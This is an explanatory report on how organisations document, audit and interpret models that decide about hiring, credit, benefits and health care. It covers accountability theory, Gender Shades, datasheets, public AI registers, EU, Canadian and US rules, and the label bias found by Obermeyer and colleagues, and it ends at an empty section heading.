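# Understanding a model before it makes decisions about people: documentation, audits and interpretability

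## What has to be known about a model that decides about people

Employers, banks, benefit offices and hospitals use models to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, whose claim to pay and whom to treat. A model is a program fitted to data that turns information about a case into a score, a label or a piece of text. Some models are short enough to read, such as a points table for credit. In others, a learning procedure has adjusted millions of numbers until the outputs matched past examples, and the people who ran it often cannot say what the finished model relies on. An organisation has to answer for the decisions it makes with either kind of model, and it learns enough to do that mainly through documentation, testing, interpretability methods and audits.

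### The model and the system around it

In a hypothetical example, an employer buys a model from a software company and uses it to screen 1,000 applicants, 600 for warehouse jobs and 400 for finance jobs. The model scores each application. The employer's recruitment software compares the score with a threshold, and a recruiter reads the applications that score above it and picks people to interview.

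The model supplies only the score. The threshold, the software, the recruiter and the rules the recruiter follows belong to the decision system, the whole arrangement that produces a decision about a person. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the example, these are the estimate of how well an applicant would do, the applicant's place on the recruiter's list, the recruiter's choice and the rejection email. If the employer raises the threshold, fewer applicants pass even though the model hasn't changed. A vendor can therefore test a model thoroughly and still know little about how a particular customer's applicants will fare.

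The software company is the vendor (the "provider" in the EU AI Act) and the employer is the deployer. Each knows things the other doesn't. The vendor knows what data went into the model, and the deployer knows who applies, where the threshold sits and whether recruiters ever overrule the list. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting problem of "many hands", in which several parties contribute to an outcome and it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. It revisits a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, that applied the idea to computing and described other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss faults as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and software firms keep ownership of a product while denying liability for it in the terms of service.

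### Answering for a decision

"Accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives a narrower definition, which later writers on algorithms have borrowed: an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, regulator, ombudsman or journalist. The consequences may be a fine or merely bad publicity, but if none are possible, the actor is only handing over information, on Bovens's account.

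Transparency falls short of accountability because publishing documents does not oblige anyone in particular to examine them. An employer that posts a forty-page description of its screening model on its website is transparent, but it becomes accountable when a tribunal can ask why the threshold is set where it is and can act on a poor answer. A model simple enough to read would not make the employer accountable either. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, applies Bovens's definition and treats accountability as broader than interpretability, since somebody must still answer to a forum, be judged against a standard, and face possible consequences.

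Cooper and colleagues derive from Bovens four questions to settle in each case: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not have caused the harm directly. It may be accountable because of its seniority, money or ability to explain. A bought model will usually have more than one accountable party. *Computer Says No* (2021) draws on Wieringa's account of algorithmic accountability, in which several actors over a system's life must each explain and justify their own part. In the hiring example, the vendor would answer for the training data, and the employer for the threshold and the choice to buy the model.

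Having the documentation for a model does not guarantee that anyone can explain the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that safety documents written under time pressure, sometimes by AI, no longer show that a human understands the system. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and to list what they do not understand and whether it matters. They write about the release of the most advanced AI systems, but the same standard applies to models that decide about people. A head of recruitment who approves a screening model should be able to predict roughly how a higher threshold would change the shortlist, and to name the evidence that would make her withdraw approval. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests of this kind but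 not yet tried them, so it is not known whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a system from people who have only been well briefed.

### Five questions and the tools that address them

An organisation that has to give such an account needs answers to these questions:

1. What did the vendor build the model to predict, and from what data? A hiring model may predict whom earlier recruiters chose, which is not the same as who does the job well. The tool here is the datasheet, a structured account of where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is fit for.
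2. How often is the model wrong, and for whom? Tests on cases with known outcomes supply the error rates. Vendors can report them in a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, its test results by group and its limits.
3. Why does the model give a particular score? Interpretability methods address this, from estimates of how much each item on an application form added to the score to study of the model's internal workings.
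4. What do staff do with the score? No test of the model alone can settle this, because the answer lies in the recruiters' habits. An audit of the whole decision system can.
5. Who can challenge the result, and with what effect? An applicant needs to know that a model played a part, whom to write to and who has the power to change the outcome. An auditor can check whether that route exists and whether it has ever changed a decision.

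*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against predetermined criteria. An audit can in principle cover all five. The documents cover less, since even a perfect model card contains nothing about the recruiter.

That gap matters because a human in the process may add less than the organisation supposes. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, expects that automation bias, the tendency to assume that the computer knows best, will often leave medical decisions to AI even where a doctor formally makes them. Stier offers this as a warning, without measurements. The invented employer could measure what its recruiters add by having them read a sample of applications from below the threshold and counting how many they would advance. If recruiters read no applications from below the threshold, the threshold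 alone is rejecting those applicants, whatever the written policy.

### Gender Shades and the turn to documentation

Much current practice goes back to a test of three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two collections of photographs that researchers used as benchmarks, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They then assembled a set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which was much more evenly balanced by sex and skin type. In April and May 2017 they evaluated the products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

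Overall accuracy was 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Microsoft's product, the best of the three overall, shows how an average hides such a gap. Its total error rate was 6.3%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. Multiplying each group's share by its error rate and adding the results gives back the total:

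0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% ≈ 6.3%

About 70% of the errors fell on roughly a fifth of the people. The overall error rate also depends on who is in the test set. With the mix of people in Adience, the more skewed of the two older collections, the same four error rates would average about 2.7%, less than half the overall rate measured here, even though the product would be the same.

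Customers could not have learned this from the vendors. Buolamwini and Gebru found no mention of training data in the product descriptions and no results on existing benchmarks, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Their figures describe products from 2017 and a narrow task, but the lack of documentation was a general problem. Also in 2018, Gebru and another group proposed datasheets for datasets. Model cards followed in 2019. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Spitzer, Raji, Gebru and colleagues, recommended that developers publish results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as age and race together.

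### Behaviour and mechanism

Gender Shades showed which groups the products failed, but not why. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked separately at the South African photographs, which had the most consistent pose and lighting, so picture quality did not fully explain it. They suggested that skin colour might not be the whole cause either, and that the training data might have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman or a man. They could not determine the cause from outside the products.

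A model's behaviour is which outputs follow from which inputs and how often those outputs are right. Its mechanism is the internal computation that produces the outputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a definition of opacity based on this distinction, under which a model is opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reduce this opacity in neural networks. They observe that engineers specify how such a network learns but not what it learns. Studies of behaviour and mechanism can support each other. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) proposes using behavioural tests to find a pattern and mechanistic work to investigate how it arises, although findings about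 a model's internal parts are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across settings.

People disagree about whether an organisation needs to know how a model works before using it, and the fullest debate concerns medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes how critics of interpretability requirements argue from such cases that if careful trials are enough for a drug, careful tests should be enough for a model. Theories about mechanism can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. And if the interpretable model is less accurate, choosing it harms someone, such as a patient whose diagnosis is missed or a capable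 applicant whom the employer turns away.

Some people want more than test results because passing a finite set of tests cannot prove that a claim about a model's behaviour holds everywhere, although a single counterexample can refute it (*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, 2026). *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform about equally well on data like their training data but differently on other data. A buyer who compared only the usual test results could not tell them apart. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a model that predicted death from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk of dying than the general population. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The prediction fitted the records, so more testing on the same records would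 have confirmed it, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go without intensive care would have put those patients in danger.

The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither consensus nor a trend over time. One rebuttal it collected is that a drug's measured effect carries over to ordinary practice better than a model's accuracy does. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed specialists during training, but in a poorly lit hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs. Another rebuttal is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she is giving it to this patient, even if the chemistry is obscure. Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded that explanations would make a model's accuracy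 carry over. They reply that open information about training data would reveal the problem, and that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation. They do find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, questions whether people have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Rudin considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, which would move the burden of proof to the vendor. Rudin also reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model.

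*Data over dialogue* cites a citizen jury whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings, so the argument for putting accuracy first is somewhat weaker for hiring than for medicine. If the vendor tested the screening model only on warehouse recruitment, even good results give the employer no reason to trust its scores for the 400 finance applicants. The employer can test the model on past finance applications without knowing how it works internally. That knowledge is more useful where nobody can collect the relevant cases in advance, or where a rejected applicant has a right to a reason and "the model is usually accurate" does not count as one. It is uncertain how much of it current methods can provide for a large neural network, and Barez and colleagues include false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the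 risks of relying on these methods.

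## Listing the systems in use and the legal duties that apply

An employer cannot account for a model it does not know it is using, so it first needs a list of the systems that make or shape decisions about people. The list should be detailed enough to show which systems to examine first and which laws apply.

### What belongs on the list

New York City agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year under Local Law 35. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) breaks the legal definition into three conditions. The tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method. It must make decisions or assist in making them. And those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. The second condition is usefully broad because it covers even a score that an official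 only looks at before deciding.

An organisation listing systems for its own use can drop the first condition. Suppose someone has set the employer's recruitment software to reject anyone with a year-long gap between jobs. The rule involves no machine learning, but it rejects people just as a model would, and the employer is responsible for it too. Dropping the condition also avoids arguments about what counts as AI.

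Many models come into use without the employer deciding to buy one. A vendor adds a ranking feature to software the employer already licenses, or a recruitment agency screens candidates with its own product and passes on only those who pass. Contracts, invoices and release notes will reveal some of these tools. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou (2026) used state contract records to show that the New York State Police had Dataminr, a threat-monitoring product that the state's own inventory listed only for another agency. To find features that don't appear on any invoice, the employer can also spend an afternoon following one application from submission to rejection email and asking at each step whether software scored, sorted, flagged or delayed it.

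Each entry should describe the decision as well as the software. For the invented employer's screening model, it might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether a recruiter reads an application |
| People affected | About 1,000 applicants: 600 for warehouse jobs, 400 for finance jobs |
| Vendor and version | Name, version number, date of last update |
| What the score predicts | To be confirmed with the vendor |
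| Threshold, and who set it | Current value, head of recruitment, date |
| What staff can do | Pick from applications above the threshold; nobody reads the rest |
| Test evidence | Vendor's tests on warehouse recruitment; none for finance |
| Legal classification | Law, provision relied on, name of the person who decided |
| Route for challenge | None at present |

The entry is useful even half-finished, because its gaps identify the work left to do. It already shows that the model rejects finance applicants on no relevant evidence and that they have nowhere to complain.

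The organisation then has to decide which systems to examine first. It can ask how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, and whether anyone could undo the damage in time. A benefit office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it cannot reverse an eviction that followed. A tool that suggests interview times can wait. The number of people affected also matters, but multiplying it by a harm score could rank a rare, grave error below a common nuisance. It is safer to rank systems by the worst plausible harm and use the number of people affected to break ties.

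### Public registers and what they leave out

Some governments publish their inventories. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They grouped the registers' fields into 23 kinds of information and checked which ones each register included. Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible, and most had a description and a stage of development. Two registers had fields for risks (the Dutch and the American), two for the legal basis (the French and the Dutch) and two for external evaluation (the French and the American). Only the US federal inventory had a field for appeals, so someone harmed by a system could usually learn that it exists and who runs it, but not how to challenge it.

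Agencies did not always supply the information they were asked for. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but its fields were on average 54.9% complete. Argentina's was 100% complete but had only five fields. Das and Guha therefore warn against judging a register by either its number of fields or its completion rate alone.

They also checked whether two lists for the same country included the same systems. The Dutch national register held 1,507 records and a Europe-wide repository held 168 for the Netherlands, but they could match only nine. The overlap was greatest for Norway, where 48 of the repository's 65 records also appeared in the national inventory, which had 179. Differences in naming and language will have hidden some matches, so the true overlap is probably higher, but readers still can't assume that a register lists every system in use.

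New York City's register has more detail than most. According to its entry for a model that the child welfare agency uses, staff can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and the model ranks open cases by the likelihood of severe harm to a child so that reviewers see the highest-ranked ones. The entry gives the years of the training data and the size of the test set (205,241 observations) but not the test result, so readers can't tell how often the model missed a child who later came to harm.

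In 2025, 58 agencies took part in the city's register. Of these, 19 reported a total of 86 tools and 39 reported none. The total rose from 55 tools the year before, which could reflect new tools, better reporting or both. Some of the 39 agencies surely had no tools, but the register doesn't show which ones overlooked tools they had.

State auditors have criticised this reliance on the agencies' own reports. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, made three recommendations to the city, and a follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found all three only partially implemented, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had not completed its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for data quality, its monitoring of accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city still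 has no complete inventory and no formal process for handling public concerns, and that agencies undergo risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city plans a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability and has budgeted six positions for it. The office was due by June, but as of the end of August the city had announced nothing further about its work.

The state government's own list is thinner. Zou reports that 13 of roughly 100 state agencies declared 19 programs. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed tools for checking documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The state published the list with a warning that its technology office had not independently validated the entries. An organisation can avoid an incomplete, unchecked list by having someone other than the tool's owner compare the inventory with purchasing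 records, and by requiring any department that reports no tools to sign a declaration.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The inventory matters legally because duties depend on what a system is used for. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. One group of these is defined by use and includes systems for recruiting and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and grading students. Lawyers often call these stand-alone systems, to distinguish them from AI built into a regulated product such as a medical device.

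The Act divides the work between the vendor and the deployer.

| Duty | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and rights throughout the system's life | Monitor the system in use; report serious risks and suspend use |
| Data governance | Examine training and test data for relevance, errors and bias | Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls them |
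| Technical documentation | Write it before sale and keep it current; supply instructions for use | Follow the instructions; keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can interpret, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No duty | Carry one out before first use, if the deployer is in a listed category |

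In a fundamental rights impact assessment, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The Act requires this assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The hypothetical employer is none of these, so it does not have to assess the effect on applicants' rights, though doing so would be sensible. The other deployer duties still apply because its screening model is high-risk.

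An employer that deploys a model also legally becomes its vendor, with the vendor's duties, if it puts its own name on the model, modifies it substantially or uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose. A company that tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs may take on these duties without realising it.

None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bank's credit model will therefore come under the rules eight months before most diagnostic software. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

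The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, a single unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its first copy of a screening model in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged product in 2029, and an employer that buys it then may receive none of the documentation the Act would otherwise require unless the contract calls for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were on the market before the start date.

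Two smaller amendments affect deployers now. The first weakens the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. The second allows, but does not require, deployers to test for bias and correct it by exceptionally processing sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The original Act gave this permission only to vendors of high-risk systems. Deployers must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards.

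Data protection law fills part of the gap until 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation already requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Omnibus allows deployers to reuse relevant parts of that assessment in the later fundamental rights assessment, so an organisation that does the first one properly now will have less to write later.

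### Canada's scored questionnaire

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system in an administrative decision, it completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose answers produce a score that determines a level from I to IV. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined a version with 65 questions on risk, covering the project, the algorithm, the decision and the data, and 41 on mitigation, such as consultation and bias testing.

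The risk answers produce a raw score as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. A result up to 25% gives level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. Suppose a system has a raw score of 54%. With few mitigation measures it stays at 54% and falls in level III. With enough of them the score becomes

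54% × 0.85 = 45.9%

which is level II. The difference is important, because a human has to make the final decision at levels III and IV but not at the lower two. A department can therefore move a system out of the stricter category by answering the mitigation questions well, even though the decision is just as serious for the person concerned.

This assessment has an advantage over the EU's because its result triggers specific duties. At level II these include peer review, basic bias testing, quarterly reviews, a way for staff to override the system and a way for people to seek recourse. Its weakness is that much of the published document consists of yes-or-no answers. Das and colleagues note that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation.

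The study examined a system that sorts applications for visitor visas from abroad. The immigration department had placed it in level II. Readers of the assessment and the accompanying peer review could learn that the model is a decision tree, which people can follow branch by branch, and that the department retrains it every three months. They could also learn that the model can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers, who do not see its analysis, can refuse an application. The department had considered more complex models but kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

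Applicants did not receive the explanation. The published material does not specify which facts about an applicant the model uses, what determines an application's tier, or how the tier affects the wait. The assessment mentions bias testing, audit trails and records of overrides, but often notes that the documents are not public. It refers to testing for gender bias but says little about nationality, which applicants suspected mattered a great deal.

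Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. In the posts about visitor visas, people compared bank balances, guessed at thresholds and used one another's waiting times to predict their own. One person asked whether C$1,500 had been too little for a four-hour stopover. The assessment had rated the effect on rights and freedoms "little to no impact", while applicants described missed family visits and job offers that could not wait.

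The posts are weaker evidence than the documents. Only about 5% of them fell in the groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas, and people who post after a refusal are not typical applicants. Officers made those refusals, so even a perfect account of the sorting model would not have explained them, though it could have explained some of the waiting. The study suggests a simple test for deployers, which is to show the published description to someone who has received a decision from the system and see whether that person can work out what the model did in their case and whom to ask about it.

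### State rules and bank guidance in the United States

American deployers' duties depend on their state and industry. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad act on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, which would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower act, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act drops both requirements and instead requires deployers to notify the people affected, explain decisions that go against them, and give them a chance to correct the data and obtain human review.

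California has two sets of rules that can cover the same hiring tool. Civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems, including those that only help a person decide, and require employers to keep related records for four years. Privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026 require larger businesses to assess privacy risks. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must also notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about work, credit, housing, education or health care, explain on request how the technology was used, and in many cases let people opt out.

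Banks have kept model inventories longer than anyone else. In 2011 guidance usually known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked them to list their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor them in use. Federal regulators replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that keeps these practices but ties the effort more closely to a model's importance. The new guidance is not binding law. It excludes generative AI, so it covers a bank's statistical credit model but not a language model that summarises loan files for the same credit officer. Much of the available advice still describes the older Colorado act and the 2011 document, so a deployer should take its duties from the current official texts.

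### How a tool falls out of scope

Each of these regimes applies only to systems that meet its definition, and the organisation that would bear the duties is usually the first to judge whether its system does. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The invented employer might claim this exception because a recruiter picks the interviewees, but the claim should fail for applications below the threshold, because nobody reads them. Whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers a hiring tool similarly depends on how much the tool contributes to the decision.

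In the EU, a vendor can declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Software that sorts applications by the job title on the form would qualify. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people, which rules out CV scoring that predicts how well an applicant will work, even if the vendor describes it as preparation. The vendor must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in a public EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. The Omnibus kept those duties but deleted two items from the public entry, including the short summary of why the vendor considers the system not to be high-risk. The public can still see which exemption the vendor relies on, but not why the vendor thinks it applies, so a deployer should ask for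 the full assessment before buying the system.

Descriptions of the technology can have the same effect. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files for officers. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and issued generic refusals. According to Das and colleagues, the department says Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not an AI system, and makes no decisions. Even if both claims are accurate, the tool would still affect decisions by determining what an officer reads first. New York State's inventory left out "back-office or purely internal AI tools", a phrase that could cover software for flagging benefit claims for investigation. The inventory also omits the state's criminal justice agency, which runs intelligence hubs and funds police technology. The agency told Zou that the technology office had found that none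 of the agency's products met the state's definition of AI. California reported that none of its state agencies had used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public disputes over several programs.

Some exclusions are reasonable, since a law that covered every spreadsheet would make the serious cases harder to find. The organisation's own inventory should still list the excluded tools. Each of their entries should name the provision that excludes the tool, the facts that the exclusion depends on and the person who made the judgement. If the exclusion depends on human review, the employer can use its records to check how many applications a recruiter opened and how often the recruiter departed from the model's ranking.

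## Documenting the training data

The hypothetical employer's inventory entry left one item for the vendor to confirm: what the score predicts. That depends on the data the vendor used to build the model, which determine what the model learned to reproduce and whose records it learned from. A datasheet usually records both.

### The questions in a datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions for dataset creators fall into seven groups, from why the dataset was created to how it will be maintained. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. The table shows one shortened question from each group,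 with invented answers that the vendor of the screening model might give.

| Group | Question | Useless answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? | To improve hiring | Five employers kept these records to administer applications; we reused them to train a model |
| Composition | Does each record have a label? | Yes, suitability | Yes: whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview. We have no data on job performance |
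| Collection | Did the people described consent to this use? | We comply with privacy law | They agreed to the use of their data for one vacancy. Nobody asked them about training a model |
| Processing and labelling | What did you clean or remove? | Standard cleaning | We deleted 4,100 applications without a fixed address |
| Uses | What should nobody use the data for? | Users should exercise judgement | Finance jobs: every record concerns warehouse work |
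| Distribution | Do third parties restrict access? | See our terms | Two employers forbid copying; an auditor can inspect their records at our office |
| Maintenance | How long may you keep the data? | As long as necessary | Two years. We then delete the records, but the model trained on them stays in use until the next retraining |

The useless answers are all true, and a reviewer who only checks that every box contains text will accept them. A better check is whether the same answer could appear, word for word, in the datasheet of a very different dataset.

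Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, turned such judgements into points. A dataset typically earns 1 for a well-documented item, 0 for a partly documented one and −1 for a poor or absent one. They average the points within each of five areas and colour an area green if its average exceeds 0.79. The data collection area has eleven criteria. A dataset with full marks on ten of them and −1 for its sampling strategy would score (10 − 1) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.82, which is green, even though nobody could tell how the people in it were selected. A deployer that scores datasheets should therefore require vendors to pass the label and sampling items separately.

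The wording of the questions also affects what people will answer. Gebru and colleagues first put legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but found that product teams tended to avoid it. They moved those questions into the stages where they arise and, after advice from lawyers, asked for facts instead of asking whether the team had complied with regulations. A buyer can do the same by asking "What did applicants agree to?", which is harder to deflect than "Is your data lawful?"

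### When the label differs from the goal

The answer about the label matters most, because a model learns to predict whatever outcome its builders chose, even if the deployer wanted something else. The best-documented case comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial models to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such model's scores, along with medical and insurance records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

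Black patients were sicker, on average, than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

The model did not use race as an input. The manufacturer had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients had $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work and child care, as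 well as patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' bias. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, an accurate forecast of cost would understate how sick Black patients were.

The researchers then trained three new models, changing only the label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

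| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which was a loss because the programme was partly meant to save money. Predicting cost therefore had some justification. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because undiagnosed conditions are not counted.

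The larger change often quoted from the same study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The change measures how far the original scores were from treating equally ill patients equally, and no relabelled model achieved a change that large.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

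Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

A complete datasheet could have missed all this. In the composition section, the manufacturer could have accurately written that the label was total medical expenditure in the following year, taken from insurance claims, with few values missing. Readers would find the error only if they compared that description with the programme's purpose and asked which patients might be very ill but have low medical costs. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, meaning that a measure captures what its users intend,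 although it may contain enough information to expose a failure. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, compared five later templates with a set of recommendations for health data and found that none calls for a description of bias introduced by labelling.

The deployer therefore has to make the comparison itself:

1. Write down the goal without mentioning any column in the data. For the invented employer, this is to find people who will do the warehouse job well.
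2. Write down the label exactly. Here it is whether a recruiter at one of five other firms invited the applicant to interview.
3. List the ways in which someone could meet the goal and still get a poor label. A reliable worker might have applied to a recruiter who disliked gaps between jobs.
4. Find another measure of the goal, such as attendance and picking errors after six months, and check whether people from different groups with equal scores do equally well on it.

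Supervisors' ratings would be a weaker choice for the last step. Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender bias affect those too.

### People whose outcomes nobody knows

The employer has attendance records only for the people it hired. Lenders and benefit offices have the same problem, since lenders see repayments only on the loans they made and benefit offices discover fraud only in the claims they investigate.

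Suppose a bank received 1,000 applications, lent to 600 people and saw 30 of them default, a rate of 5%. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. If 10% of them would have, the rate for all applicants is (30 + 40) ÷ 1,000 = 7%. If 40% would have, it is (30 + 160) ÷ 1,000 = 19%. The records of the 600 loans contain no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, yet the bank will use a model trained on those records to score people like the 400.

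Past decisions can also distort the records of people who were accepted. If loan officers lent to people without permanent jobs only when they had large savings, the data will show that such borrowers repay well. A model without information about savings will then underestimate the risk of lending to later applicants without permanent jobs. The asthma patients in the pneumonia records looked safe for a similar reason.

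Some developers fill in the missing outcomes by recording every rejected applicant as a failure. The label then records the old decision, so the new model learns to imitate the previous recruiters. A better approach is to keep the rejected applicants in the data and mark their outcomes as unknown. Two of the standard datasheet questions can reveal the problem if the vendor answers them properly. One is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, how it differs from that set. The other is what information is missing from individual records and why.

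Documentation alone will not supply the missing outcomes. A lender may be able to learn from a credit bureau how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but this helps only with those who found another loan. A deployer can also accept a small random sample of people below the threshold and track their outcomes. A lender that does this will make some bad loans, but the results are the only direct evidence of whether the threshold is in the right place. In hiring, this may require only some extra interviews if the employer wants to know who would pass one.

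### Missing groups and proxies for protected traits

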